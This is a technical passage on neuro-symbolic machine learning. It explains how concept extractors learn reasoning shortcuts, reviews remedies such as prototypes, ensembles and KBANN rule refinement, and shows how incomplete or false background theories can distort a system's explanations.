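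Without concept labels, a developer can train several networks from different starting weights and compare their concepts. Differences indicate a shortcut, but the networks may agree only because they all learned the same shortcut.

Another test is to change the rule after training. rsbench includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with a version of the ambulance example. When Bortolotti and colleagues switched to the emergency rules, DeepProbLog's F1 for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. An ordinary network without a theory fell from 0.93 to 0.47, so leaving the theory out does not prevent the drop.

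If the sample reveals an error, renaming the concepts fixes it when the extractor has consistently swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", but not when it has merged them, because its output then lacks the information needed to separate them.

### Remedies and what they act on

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the theory, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the range of mappings that the network can learn. More varied data acts on the second cause, as the two extra sums did in the digit example. The other remedies act as follows:

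| Remedy | Acts on | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for some concepts | Objective | Annotators' time | The network may still be wrong on combinations without labels |
| Extra tasks that share concepts | Theory | Labels for those tasks | Some shortcuts may fit all the tasks |
| Extra rules | Theory | An expert's time | Requires a true rule that separates the confused concepts |
| Prototypes | Objective | At least one labelled image for most concepts | Images of the same concept must look alike to the network |
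| Reconstruction | Objective | A second network that redraws the image from the concepts | Doesn't prevent swaps, and is very hard with photographs |
| Entropy term, which rewards using all concepts equally often | Objective | Very little | No guarantee, and a poor fit for rare concepts |
| Contrastive learning | Objective | Designing changes that preserve the concepts | No guarantee, and doesn't prevent swaps |
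| Smoothing, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1 | Objective | Very little | The network can still mix several wrong answers |
| Processing objects separately | Network | Finding each object in the image | No help with confusion inside one object, such as shape with colour |

Extra tasks can be very effective, but the choice of task matters. The sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 alone allow 60 ways to read the four digits. If the network also has to say whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it has to give the product instead of the comparison, 4 remain. Marconato and colleagues say that sums and products leave only the intended reading, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products. All three tasks together leave only the intended reading.

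The emergency rule works as an extra task for the car. Training on both rules leaves only the four remappings that are right in every emergency. All four detect pedestrians correctly, but they can still get the red light wrong when there is a pedestrian, since the car has to stop anyway.

An extra rule can remove many shortcuts but may not remove all of them. When the car also needed a green light to go, there were 823,543 remappings. A rule that a light is never red and green at once removes two of the eight combinations. Five of the remaining six mean "stop", which leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 remappings. Some tasks, such as addition, have no such rule to add because their rules are already complete.

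Processing objects separately helps most with mix-ups between objects. In the three-bit example, this reduces the 6 mappings for the "all three" rule to 1 and the 24 for the "odd number" rule to 4. If the same network also reads every bit, only 1 of those 4 remains, because flipping all three bits would change the label. In a street photograph, another program first has to find the pedestrians and traffic lights, and its mistakes carry over to the concepts.

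Reconstruction and contrastive learning both discourage the network from merging concepts. A network that maps 3 and 5 to the same digit cannot reconstruct both correctly. Contrastive learning trains the network to assign the same concepts to slightly altered versions of an image and different concepts to different images. The alterations must not change the correct concept, as rotating a 6 too far does by turning it into a 9. Even if either method prevented every merger in the driving example, the five one-to-one shortcuts would remain.

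Builders can combine remedies, but some work against each other. Smoothing keeps the network uncertain, for example, while concept labels push it towards certainty.

### How many labels are enough?

In theory, very few labels can be enough. Takemura and colleagues return to their four images of the digits 0 to 3, where eight readings fit the constraints. The label for the first image leaves two readings, and the label for the second leaves one. If there are k shortcuts and each label has r possible values, identifying the right mapping takes at least

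⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels, which here is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2. The driving example needs three, one for each combination that means "stop".

Their program can also add labels one at a time until no alternative is left. It needed two labels for the ten digits of MNIST-EvenOdd and 21 for BDD-OIA, one for every concept. For SDD-OIA, it failed to remove all the shortcuts.

These numbers apply when the network already treats all images of a concept alike, so that one label is enough for all of them. Real networks may not do this. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training images of MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's concept F1 was still only 0.01.

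### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia developed a method, published in October 2025, that makes better use of a few labels. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. The prototype of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled images. The probability of concept c for a new image depends on the distance d_c between the image and the prototype:

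P(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j²)

The sum covers all the mutually exclusive options. If the squared distance is 1 to "pedestrian" and 3 to "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is 0.88.

In each round of training, the program computes the prototypes from a sample of the images with concept labels and trains the network to classify any remaining ones. It also applies the usual loss for the theory to the images that have only task labels. This loss can still move an image towards the wrong concept, but the nearest prototypes have the most influence on where it moves. An ordinary network has no prototypes to guide it when it processes an image without concept labels.

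For the two artificial tasks, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per class, which gave 10 labelled images for MNIST-EvenOdd and 9 for Kand-Logic. For comparison, they pretrained ordinary networks on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table shows the percentage of correct concepts:

| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretrained on the labels | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
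| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 13 | 51 | 95 |
| | Semantic loss | 8 | 52 | 98 |
| | DeepProbLog | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| | CCN+ | 3 | 33 | 96 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 36 | 90 | 91 |
| | Semantic loss | 35 | 91 | 92 |
| | DeepProbLog | 39 | 92 | 94 |

Nearly all of the improvement on Kand-Logic came from the labels, since pretraining did almost as well. The prototypes made a large difference only for handwritten digits, which vary more in appearance.

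They also compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores are concept F1:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
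| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Remedies that fail alone can therefore work when combined. The entropy term pushes the network to use all ten digits, and the labels determine what two of them mean.

The results on real driving images were much weaker. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts each, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but scores varied between runs by about as much. Collapse fell from 82% to 35%, so the network used more of its concepts but still mostly got them wrong. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per concept removes as many definite shortcuts as labelling every image if the embeddings form a separate cluster for each concept. The embeddings of dashcam photographs with many objects probably don't form such clusters.

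Leaving a concept without any labelled image is also risky, because the program then places its prototype at random among the others. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled class and to 0.42 with two.

### Making a network show its doubt

When shortcuts remain, a network can at least be unsure about the concepts they affect. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) produce this uncertainty by averaging the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble. They train the networks one after another and reward each for predicting the right labels with different concepts from the earlier ones.

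Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another labels both as "pedestrian". When a pedestrian crosses, the average of their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Both networks classify green lights correctly, so the average still gives those a high probability. The system can then output the explanation "a pedestrian or a red light, therefore stop", which is true. It has to average the networks' actions as well as their concepts, because two independent concepts with probability 0.5 would give "stop" a probability of only 0.75, although each network gives it a probability of 1.

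Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues tested BEARS on sums of the digits 0 to 4. The ensemble reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for the digits from 69 to 37 percentage points. An ordinary ensemble, without the reward for different concepts, reduced it only to 64. On BDD-OIA, the error fell from 84 to 58 points. Five to ten networks were enough, but each one adds training time. DeepProbLog's calibration error for the sums also rose from 2 to 9 points.

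The diffusion models described earlier achieve a similar effect with a single network. According to the review by Marconato and colleagues, they match or improve on BEARS in calibration, though both approaches can require a lot of computation.

A network's uncertainty about its concepts also indicates where labels would help most. In an experiment with simple coloured shapes, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues started with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. It levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random. Using the uncertainty of an ordinary DeepProbLog network did no better, because an overconfident network's uncertainty does not indicate which concepts it has learned wrongly.

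### Taking concepts from pretrained models

Another way to reduce the need for labels is to take the concepts from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Some systems use the similarity scores from CLIP, a widely used model of this kind. Others use Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems. The learned concepts could differ considerably from experts' labels, even when experts had written the descriptions. The systems often predicted the final label correctly from poor concepts.

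Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, compared the same three systems with models trained on expert labels. The table shows how often a model gives a higher score to an image that has a concept than to one that lacks it, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Images | Three vision-language systems | 340 labelled images, trained from scratch | 340 labelled images and CLIP embeddings | All images labelled |
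|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated shapes | 0.68–0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.62–0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 0.50–0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 0.45–0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The vision-language systems did little better than guessing on skin lesions, where the concepts are medical diagnoses. On birds, the system using Grounding DINO did well, but one of those using CLIP did slightly worse than guessing. These problems did not show in the task scores. On the faces, all three systems predicted the person's gender with an F1 of at least 0.98.

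The fourth column shows a hybrid method that uses CLIP's embeddings but not its concept predictions. A statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts each concept from labelled images with similar embeddings, and its predictions are more uncertain when the nearest labelled images are further away. The program uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts to label next. Labelling even 340 images can be a lot of work, since labelling all 112 concepts in each bird picture takes 38,080 yes-or-no answers in total.

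These systems learned to predict labels from concepts instead of using a background theory. CLIP and Grounding DINO are also older than today's general-purpose models, which may recognise specialised concepts better. A builder can check whether they do by testing a current model on the same labelled sample as the extractor.

### A procedure for a small labelling budget

A builder who can afford only a few hundred concept labels could proceed as follows:

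1. Count the shortcuts, or search for one if the task is too large to count. List the concepts that the alternatives confuse.
2. Use the remedies that need no concept labels. Process objects separately if possible, add true rules that separate the confused concepts, and add tasks that already have labels. Count again after each change.
3. Decide which of the remaining confusions matter. A car may never need to know what kind of obstacle is in the road, but it has to tell a pedestrian from a red light.
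4. Set aside a labelled test sample before training, with about 20 images of each combination that matters. Don't use it for training.
5. Test a pretrained vision-language model on this sample. If it is accurate on some concepts, let it label those and save the budget for the others.
6. Label at least one training image for every value of the remaining concepts. Train with prototypes, and compare the result with ordinary pretraining on the same labels.
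7. Train an ensemble of about five networks that are rewarded for disagreeing. Spend most of the remaining labels on the important concepts about which they disagree, in batches, and retrain after each batch.
8. Measure F1 and confusion on the test sample. If the system still can't tell two concepts apart, its explanations should name both, as in "a pedestrian or a red light, therefore stop".

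## What happens when the theory is incomplete or wrong

The remedies for reasoning shortcuts assume that the theory K is true. If it is, correct concepts fit the training labels as well as any others, so at worst training does not favor them. But if K is faulty, false concepts can fit the labels better than correct ones. Training then moves the extractor toward the false concepts, and more data of the same kind strengthens the error.

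### Six kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Effect on explanations | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | K says the car stops exactly when there is a red light, and leaves out pedestrians | Stops for pedestrians appear as stops for red lights | Labelled stops with no red light in the image |
| Missing concept | K has no concept for a fallen tree | Stops for trees appear as stops for red lights or pedestrians | Correct actions that no true concept accounts for |
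| False rule | "A cyclist cannot brake", from ROAD-R | No explanation can mention a braking cyclist | A single real counterexample |
| Unlisted exception | Ambulances may pass a red light in an emergency | The red light disappears from the explanation | Violations that cluster in one kind of scene |
| Contradiction | "Mounted police officer" belongs to two classes that exclude each other | No explanation can mention a mounted officer | A solver |
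| Out-of-date rule | A city begins to allow right turns at red lights | Explanations that used to be right become wrong | Violations that start on a particular date |

A solver can find a contradiction from K alone, but finding the other faults requires examples or an expert. Those faults also overlap. An exception is often missing because the theory lacks a concept needed to express it. For example, a theory without the concept "emergency" cannot express the exception for ambulances. The emergency rule that Marconato and colleagues use supplies both the concept and the exception.

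Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, sort a theory's faults by whether they make it accept too few cases or too many. Missing rules and superfluous conditions make it accept too few. Superfluous rules and missing conditions make it accept too many, and a condition written the wrong way round can do either. The ambulance exception is a missing condition, because "stop if there is a red light" should also require that there is no emergency. An auditor who knows that a theory accepts too many cases can use this distinction to look for missing conditions first.

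### A penalty for a rule with exceptions

Suppose K includes the rule that a pedestrian in the road is on a crossing. This is true in 90% of the training images that show a pedestrian, and a designer adds it to the training loss as a penalty with weight λ. Let p be the probability the network gives to the pedestrian being on a crossing. If the exceptions look just like the other images, the network has to give all of them the same p, and the average loss is

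−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p) − λ ln p

The first two terms come from the labels and the last is the semantic loss for the rule. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = (0.9 + λ) / (1 + λ)

If the exceptions look different, for example because the picture plainly shows no crossing, the network can treat them separately. The loss for such an image is −ln(1 − p) − λ ln p, which is smallest at p = λ/(1 + λ).

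| Trained probability of "on a crossing" | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions look like the other images | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The image plainly shows no crossing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the penalty makes the network overconfident in the rule. At λ = 9, its outputs imply one exception in a hundred, when there are ten. Accuracy stays the same because "on a crossing" is the more probable answer at every λ, so only comparing confidence with accuracy would reveal the problem. The error is worse in the second row, where a heavy penalty makes the network 90% confident that there is a crossing in images that don't have one, even though those images are correctly labeled.

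### A hard rule that omits an emergency

A network with a hard constraint cannot express an exception to it. Suppose an ambulance driver rightly goes through a red light in an emergency, so the training label is "go", but K contains only the two-way driving rule. With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, "go" has probability 0.08.

To raise the probability of "go", training has to lower the probabilities of the concepts. With r for the red light and q for the pedestrian, the loss is −ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − q). At r = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss grows at a rate of 1/(1 − r) = 10 with r and 1/(1 − q) = 1.25 with q, so training mainly lowers the probability of the red light. Once both probabilities have fallen to 0.05, "go" has probability 0.90 and the system explains it with "no red light and no pedestrian, therefore go". This explanation is consistent with K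 and matches what the inference layer computed, but it is false because the light was red.

What the extractor learns in the long run depends on whether the emergency is visible in the image. If the images show other cars pulling over, the extractor can learn to output "no red light" in exactly those scenes. It then gets every training label right, which it could not do with correct concepts. If nothing in the image shows the emergency, the extractor can't distinguish these scenes from other red-light scenes. Suppose 5% of the red-light images without pedestrians have the label "go". The extractor then does best by giving a red light probability 0.95 in all of them, even though the light is clearly visible.

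Labels for the concept "red light" would partly counteract this. If the loss for that label has the same weight as the loss for the action, and there is clearly no pedestrian, the two losses push r in opposite directions and balance at 0.5. The explanation is still poor, but the loss on these images stays high, so a designer can find them by sorting the training images by loss.

Softening the rule also helps, but only partly. Suppose a combination of concepts and action that breaks the rule keeps e⁻¹ = 0.37 of its score instead of none. In the original example, "go" then has probability 0.31, and a red light still has probability 0.79 given "go". The system can report "red light, but go", so the reader can see that the rule did not apply. But if the extractor assigns probability 1 to a red light, "go" has probability 0.27, and if it assigns probability 1 to there being neither a red light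 nor a pedestrian, "go" has probability 0.73. Training therefore still favours the false concepts, though less strongly than under the hard rule, where those two probabilities are 0 and 1.

### A family relation that was not in the story

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found a case of this in a trained system. The task, CLUTRR, is to read a short text about a family and work out how two of its members are related. They compared two ways of extracting the stated relations, which a fixed program then combined. One was to use Scallop to train a network through the program, using only the final answers. The other was to prompt Gemini, a general-purpose model, without further training.

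In one example, the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer from the true relations. Gemini extracted the relations correctly, so the program could not deduce an answer. Scallop's network added the false statement "Benjamin is the son of Timothy", which let the program derive the right answer. A user who looked only at the answers would have preferred Scallop.

Stein and colleagues then took all the questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini got wrong, and checked how often Scallop had used the true concepts:

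| Task | Scallop's concepts were true | More accurate system overall |
|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 0% | Gemini or a similar model, by 39 points |
| Leaf (plant species) | 16% | Trained system, by 31 points |
| CLEVR (questions about objects) | 14% | Gemini or a similar model, by 15 points |

The program for the leaf task is a decision tree from a forestry database that identifies a species by the edge, shape and texture of its leaves. Many photographs do not show these properties clearly. When people judged the disputed images, they disagreed with 59% of Scallop's edge descriptions and 60% of its shape descriptions. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so it may not be visible in a photograph. The trained system's large lead on this task therefore came mostly from descriptions that were wrong or impossible to check.

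These percentages don't measure the harm from faulty theories alone. Stein and colleagues count every false concept that leads to a right answer, including reasoning shortcuts under a correct program, and they selected the cases in which Scallop had the advantage. In their CLEVR example, the program was correct but didn't use the object whose size the network had misjudged. The family example is the clearest evidence for the mechanism in the ambulance case. It also suggests a safeguard, which is not to train the extractor through the program. The extractor then can't adapt its concepts to the program's faults, so a fault shows up as a wrong answer, or no answer, alongside correct concepts.

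### KBANN

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik developed a system that lets training correct the rules instead of the concepts. KBANN turns a theory into a neural network, trains it on examples, and leaves a second program to read the corrected rules back out. It works as follows:

1. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit in the network, with a link from each of its conditions. The link has weight 4, or −4 if the condition is negated.
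2. The unit for a rule subtracts (P − ½) × 4 from its total input, where P is the number of conditions that are not negated. A smooth function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the result into a value between 0 and 1.
3. If several rules have the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and a further unit switches on when at least one of them is on.
4. The program adds inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant. It also links neighbouring layers wherever the rules have no link, with weights close to zero.
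5. Ordinary training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights.

The rule "go if there is a green light and no pedestrian" has one condition that is not negated, so its unit subtracts 2. With a green light and no pedestrian, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, which gives a value of 0.88. If there is also a pedestrian, the result is 4 − 4 − 2 = −2, which gives a value of 0.12. Before training, the network therefore gives the same answers as the rules.

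Suppose the expert has added "emergency" as an extra input to the unit for "stop if there is a red light", with a weight near zero. If training moves that weight to −4, a red light in an emergency gives 4 − 4 − 2 = −2, so the unit switches off and the network has learned the exception. KBANN can do this because its inputs are given as facts, so when a label contradicts the rules, training can only change the rules. In the car with an inference layer, the rules are fixed and the concepts are learned, so training changes the concepts even when the rules are wrong.

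#### Finding promoters in DNA

The best-known test of KBANN used promoters, short stretches of DNA before a gene where the protein that copies the gene attaches. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague of Towell and Shavlik took 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter must contact the protein in two regions, about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene, and have a suitable "conformation". Each requirement has four alternative patterns, such as TTGACA for one of the contact regions.

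The theory was so strict that it rejected all 106 sequences, so it was right about half of them and useless as a classifier. But after training, the network that started from these rules made only 4 errors in 106, compared with 8 for an ordinary network, according to Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*. In a separate comparison with 80 training examples, Towell and Shavlik report an error rate of 7.5% for KBANN and 14.2% for FOCL, a program that edits rules directly.

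The theory was most valuable when data were scarce. With about 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, whereas an ordinary network needed more than 50. To find out why, Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same structure as the rules but random weights, and these did no better than ordinary ones. They also tried ordinary networks with links mainly to the letters used in the rules. The best of these beat the fully linked networks but did worse than KBANN. A theory that recognizes no promoters can therefore still identify the right letters and useful combinations of them.

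A second test gave a less favourable result. The task was to find the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. The theory's 23 rules classified 61% of the examples correctly. When trained on few examples, KBANN again did much better than an ordinary network, but with the largest training set it did two points worse. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the theory may have kept the network from finding a very different and better solution.

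#### Reading the rules back

Training spreads corrections over thousands of weights, so the original rules no longer describe the network. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik recover new rules by grouping links with similar weights, replacing each weight with its group's average, and removing groups that never affect a unit's output. They then adjust the units' biases.

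In one example, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four with weights of about 1.1, and it subtracts 10.9 from the total. One large link and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two large links add up to 12.2, which is enough. The small links therefore never affect the result, and the unit can be replaced by the rule "if at least two of A, C and F are true".

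This method reduced a promoter network with about 3,000 links to a short list of rules that were at least as accurate as the network on new examples. Unlike the original theory, which required every letter to match, the extracted rules accepted partial matches. They also omitted conformation. EITHER, a program that edits rules without using a network, also dropped the conformation rules, and Towell and Shavlik conclude that the deletion reflects the data and is not an artefact of their method. The agreement is good evidence that the deletion was not caused by a flaw in one program, but both programs learned from the same examples, so any bias in those examples would affect both.

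*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that the extracted rules were also more accurate than rules produced by methods that edit the theory directly.

The procedure assumes that each unit keeps its meaning during training. Towell and Shavlik found that this held in their networks, but they explain that it can fail when the theory lacks a rule, because KBANN can't create a unit for it. Training may instead alter an existing rule until it covers both cases, so a unit still named "red light rule" might also respond to fallen trees. They suggest penalising changes to the original weights, which keeps the network readable but makes real corrections harder.

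### Experiments that damage the theory on purpose

Towell and Shavlik also measured how much worse the promoter theory could get before it stopped being useful. They changed a random share of its rules or conditions, trained KBANN again, and compared it with an ordinary network:

| Damage to the theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant conditions added | Still better than an ordinary network at 50% |
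| Conditions reversed | Worse than an ordinary network at 30% |
| Rules deleted | Still better at up to 10% |
| Random rules added | Little effect |

They conclude that including a doubtful rule is better than leaving it out, but that saying nothing is better than saying something absolutely false. The evidence for including doubtful rules is weak. The random rules had four conditions on average, and each position can hold one of four letters, so a typical rule matches about one sequence in 256. Most of the random rules probably never applied. An expert's false rule is likely to apply much more often, because it is usually a plausible generalisation about common cases. The advice also depends on the system being able to correct its rules, which a hard constraint layer can't do.

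*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) repeats this kind of test on numerical knowledge, given as "landmarks" that link regions of the input to typical outputs. At the highest levels of damage, moving the regions reduced performance by 4.9% on average, deleting each landmark with probability one half reduced it by 13.7%, and shifting the outputs reduced it by 19.4%. The model still outperformed one trained on data alone in all four configurations tested with half the landmarks gone, and in 11 of 12 conditions with shifted outputs. The shifts were random and averaged zero, so errors in different landmarks could partly cancel out. Errors that all go in one direction, as they might if one expert wrote every landmark, could do more harm.

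Both experiments measured predictions and not explanations. The experiments in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* measured concepts as well. In one task the input is three handwritten bits, a, b and d, and the label is "true" if a and b are both 1 or if d is 0. The benchmark comes with extra rules that allow only the combinations 001, 010 and 000, although others also occur in the data. The extra rules are therefore false for some of the examples:

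| Extra rules | Labels correct | Concept score (0 to 1) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.776 | 11 points |
| Soft | 99.99% | 0.780 | 11 points |
| Hard | 99.97% | 0.520 | 44 points |

Enforcing the false rules strictly made the concepts much worse but left the labels almost perfect. The first bit is 0 in all three permitted combinations, so no explanation that obeys the rules can set it to 1. The hard version scored poorly in every run, while the scores in the first two rows varied widely between runs. On the real driving images, which used the experts' unaltered rules, making the rules hard lowered the concept score from 0.362 to 0.336, close to the 0.332 without rules.

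Song and Hoehndorf prove a general version of this difference. Each soft rule adds a penalty to the combinations that break it. If errors in the theory change the total penalty of any combination by at most ε, the logarithm of its probability under the theory changes by at most 2βε, where β is the overall strength of the rules. With ε = 1 and β = 1, a combination's probability can change by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. The effect of an error in a hard rule has no such limit. If the rule wrongly excludes a combination that occurs, that combination has probability zero, and the network gets no gradient that could correct the mistake.

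The limit is reassuring only if β and ε are small, since a soft rule with a large weight is practically a hard one. The kind of error also matters. On sums of handwritten digits, Song and Hoehndorf used the rules to help choose the digits for each predicted sum. The concept score was 0.915 with the intact theory and fell gradually when they deleted rules at random. They then added a false rule designed to favour a reasoning shortcut, and the chosen digits moved towards the shortcut as the rule's weight increased. A soft constraint thus gives fair protection against missing rules but little against a false rule that agrees with an error the network already tends to make.

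### Repairs and their limits

If a designer knows how often a rule fails, they can set the penalty to target that rate instead of perfect compliance. In the crossing example, the penalty becomes −λ(0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p)). When the exceptions look like the other images, the trained probability is 0.9 for every λ. But when the image plainly shows no crossing, a penalty with λ = 9 still produces a probability of 0.81. Using the correct failure rate therefore makes the explanations correct on average, but making each one correct requires the condition that distinguishes the exceptions.

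Usually nobody knows how often a rule fails. Song and Hoehndorf point out that fixed weights can't identify unreliable rules, and propose learning how reliable each rule is. This is risky if the extractor learns at the same time. An extractor that reports no red light in emergencies never breaks the driving rule, so the program would learn to treat the rule as perfectly reliable. Learning the weights only from images with concept labels avoids this, but requires such labels for the rare exceptions.

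#### Revising the rules

A program can also rewrite a rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a rule that turns correct answers into wrong ones. The model receives the rule in words, the same rule as a short program, and the cases where this happened, along with instructions to write a more precise and conservative version that keeps the rule's benefits. In the ambulance example, a few such cases might be enough for the model to write "stop at a red light unless there is an emergency".

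The same cases could also lead to "unless other cars are pulling over", which fits them equally well but is dangerous. Asking for a conservative rule favours rules that rarely apply, which is a poor default when the rule exists to prevent accidents. A designer should therefore test the new rule on cases not used in the revision, including some that the old rule got right.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022) describes a system that alternates between learning rules and learning concepts. After each round, it checks how well the current rules predict each label and how confident the network is in each reading of the input. Suppose the label is 3 and a wrong set of rules allows the pairs 0 and 4, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3. Only 5% of the examples with this label are predicted correctly, and the network reads them as 1 and 2 with 75% confidence. The pair 1 and 2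 then gets a weight of 75 as an example that the next rules should cover, and the other two pairs get a weight of zero, so the next rules are more likely to be about addition.

Revising the theory during training can correct a bad initial theory, but it gives the system more freedom than a fixed theory does. If both the rules and the concepts can change, the system can learn a false rule and false concepts that are consistent with each other. A designer who trusts part of the theory should keep that part fixed. KBANN allowed this with "definitional" rules, whose weights did not change during training.

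#### Abstaining and keeping a log

A running system can abstain when its outputs conflict with the theory. Suppose a network predicts the action directly and, in an emergency, gives probability 0.95 to "go", 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. A semantic probabilistic layer with the two-way rule keeps only "stop" with a reason (0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046) and "go" without one (0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076). After rescaling, "go" has probability 0.62, and the explanation is that there was no red light. But the layer removed 88% of the original probability. A system that abstains when the layer removes more than, say, 50% would pass this scene to a person instead of explaining it falsely.

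Abstention works only while the conflict can still be detected. If training has already taught the extractor to output "no red light" in emergencies, the layer has almost nothing to remove. A moving car also can't wait for a person to step in, so it needs a safe default action.

Even a system that doesn't abstain can log each conflict and its date. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a common alternative for knowledge graphs is to check predicted facts against the ontology afterwards and remove those that violate it. If the ontology is wrong, this step removes true facts and keeps no record of them. Keeping the removed facts in a separate list is easy and lets someone notice when one axiom is responsible for most of the removals. Dates help identify outdated rules. If the rule about right turns fails in 5 of 500 images in one month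 and 40 of 500 in the next, the traffic law may have changed.

#### Asking an expert

Ciatto and colleagues describe putting knowledge into a network as a way to control it and extracting knowledge as a way to inspect it. *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning* (Magnini, 2026) joins the two in a loop in which people inspect and verify the extracted knowledge, then refine what they put in. KBANN followed the same pattern, and its output gave biologists a specific question to settle: whether conformation matters.

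An expert's time is limited, so it makes sense to present one rule at a time, with a few cases that break it and a few that it gets right. Experts can also be wrong, especially about rules they learned from the same textbook as the person who wrote the theory. They can judge a case only if they see the original image or record, because an expert who sees only "no red light, therefore go" will approve it.

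Correcting K does not correct an extractor trained with the old version. If a designer adds the emergency exception without retraining, the extractor still outputs "no red light" when other cars pull over. The car is still right to go, but its explanation is still false. The designer has to retrain the extractor and check its concepts on emergency scenes.

### Telling a bad rule from bad data

When a labelled example contradicts the theory, the fault may lie in the rule, the label or the extractor. Someone has to look at the image, note which concepts are really present, and decide whether the labelled action was right:

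| Extractor's concepts | Action label | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The extractor, though a bad rule may have caused its error |
| Right | Wrong | The label |
| Right | Right | The rule, or a concept that K lacks |

The *ROAD-R* labels that had an object moving towards the car and away from it at once belong in the second row.

The last row relies on the fact that exact inference must derive the correct answer if the rules are true and all the concepts for an image are correct. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) demonstrates this by adding errors to true concept labels and passing the altered labels through an exact circuit. At every level of error, the share of correct answers was at least as high as the share of images whose concepts were all correct.

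An auditor can check the rules by comparing concept accuracy with action accuracy. Suppose an extractor gets every concept right in 95% of a labelled sample, but the system derives the labelled action in only 90%. Then at least 5% of the images have correct concepts but a derived action that differs from the label. Better perception can't fix these, because either the rules or the action labels are wrong. But a system that derives 99% of the labelled actions may still have a bad rule, because false concepts can compensate for it, as they did in the family example.

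The pattern of violations helps to separate bad rules from bad labels. Annotators' careless mistakes tend to spread over many rules and kinds of scene, whereas a missing exception produces violations of one rule in one kind of scene. Suppose 5% of red-light images show an emergency, and 40 labelled images break the red-light rule. If the labelling mistakes were random, about two of the 40 would show emergencies. Finding 36 would suggest that the rule lacks an exception for emergencies. Mistakes can also be systematic, for example if one annotator misunderstood a label, so checking who labelled those 36 images is worthwhile.

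Random errors alone may need to be very common before they hide a true rule. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) tests whether a system can infer which operation, such as addition or multiplication, connects its inputs to their labels when noise corrupts the observed facts. The system kept finding the operation as the noise increased, then failed abruptly between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and "exactly one of the two", and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. These were artificial tasks with a short list of candidate operations, so noise may hide real rules more easily. Still, if a rule keeps failing in data that are mostly clean, noise is an unlikely explanation.

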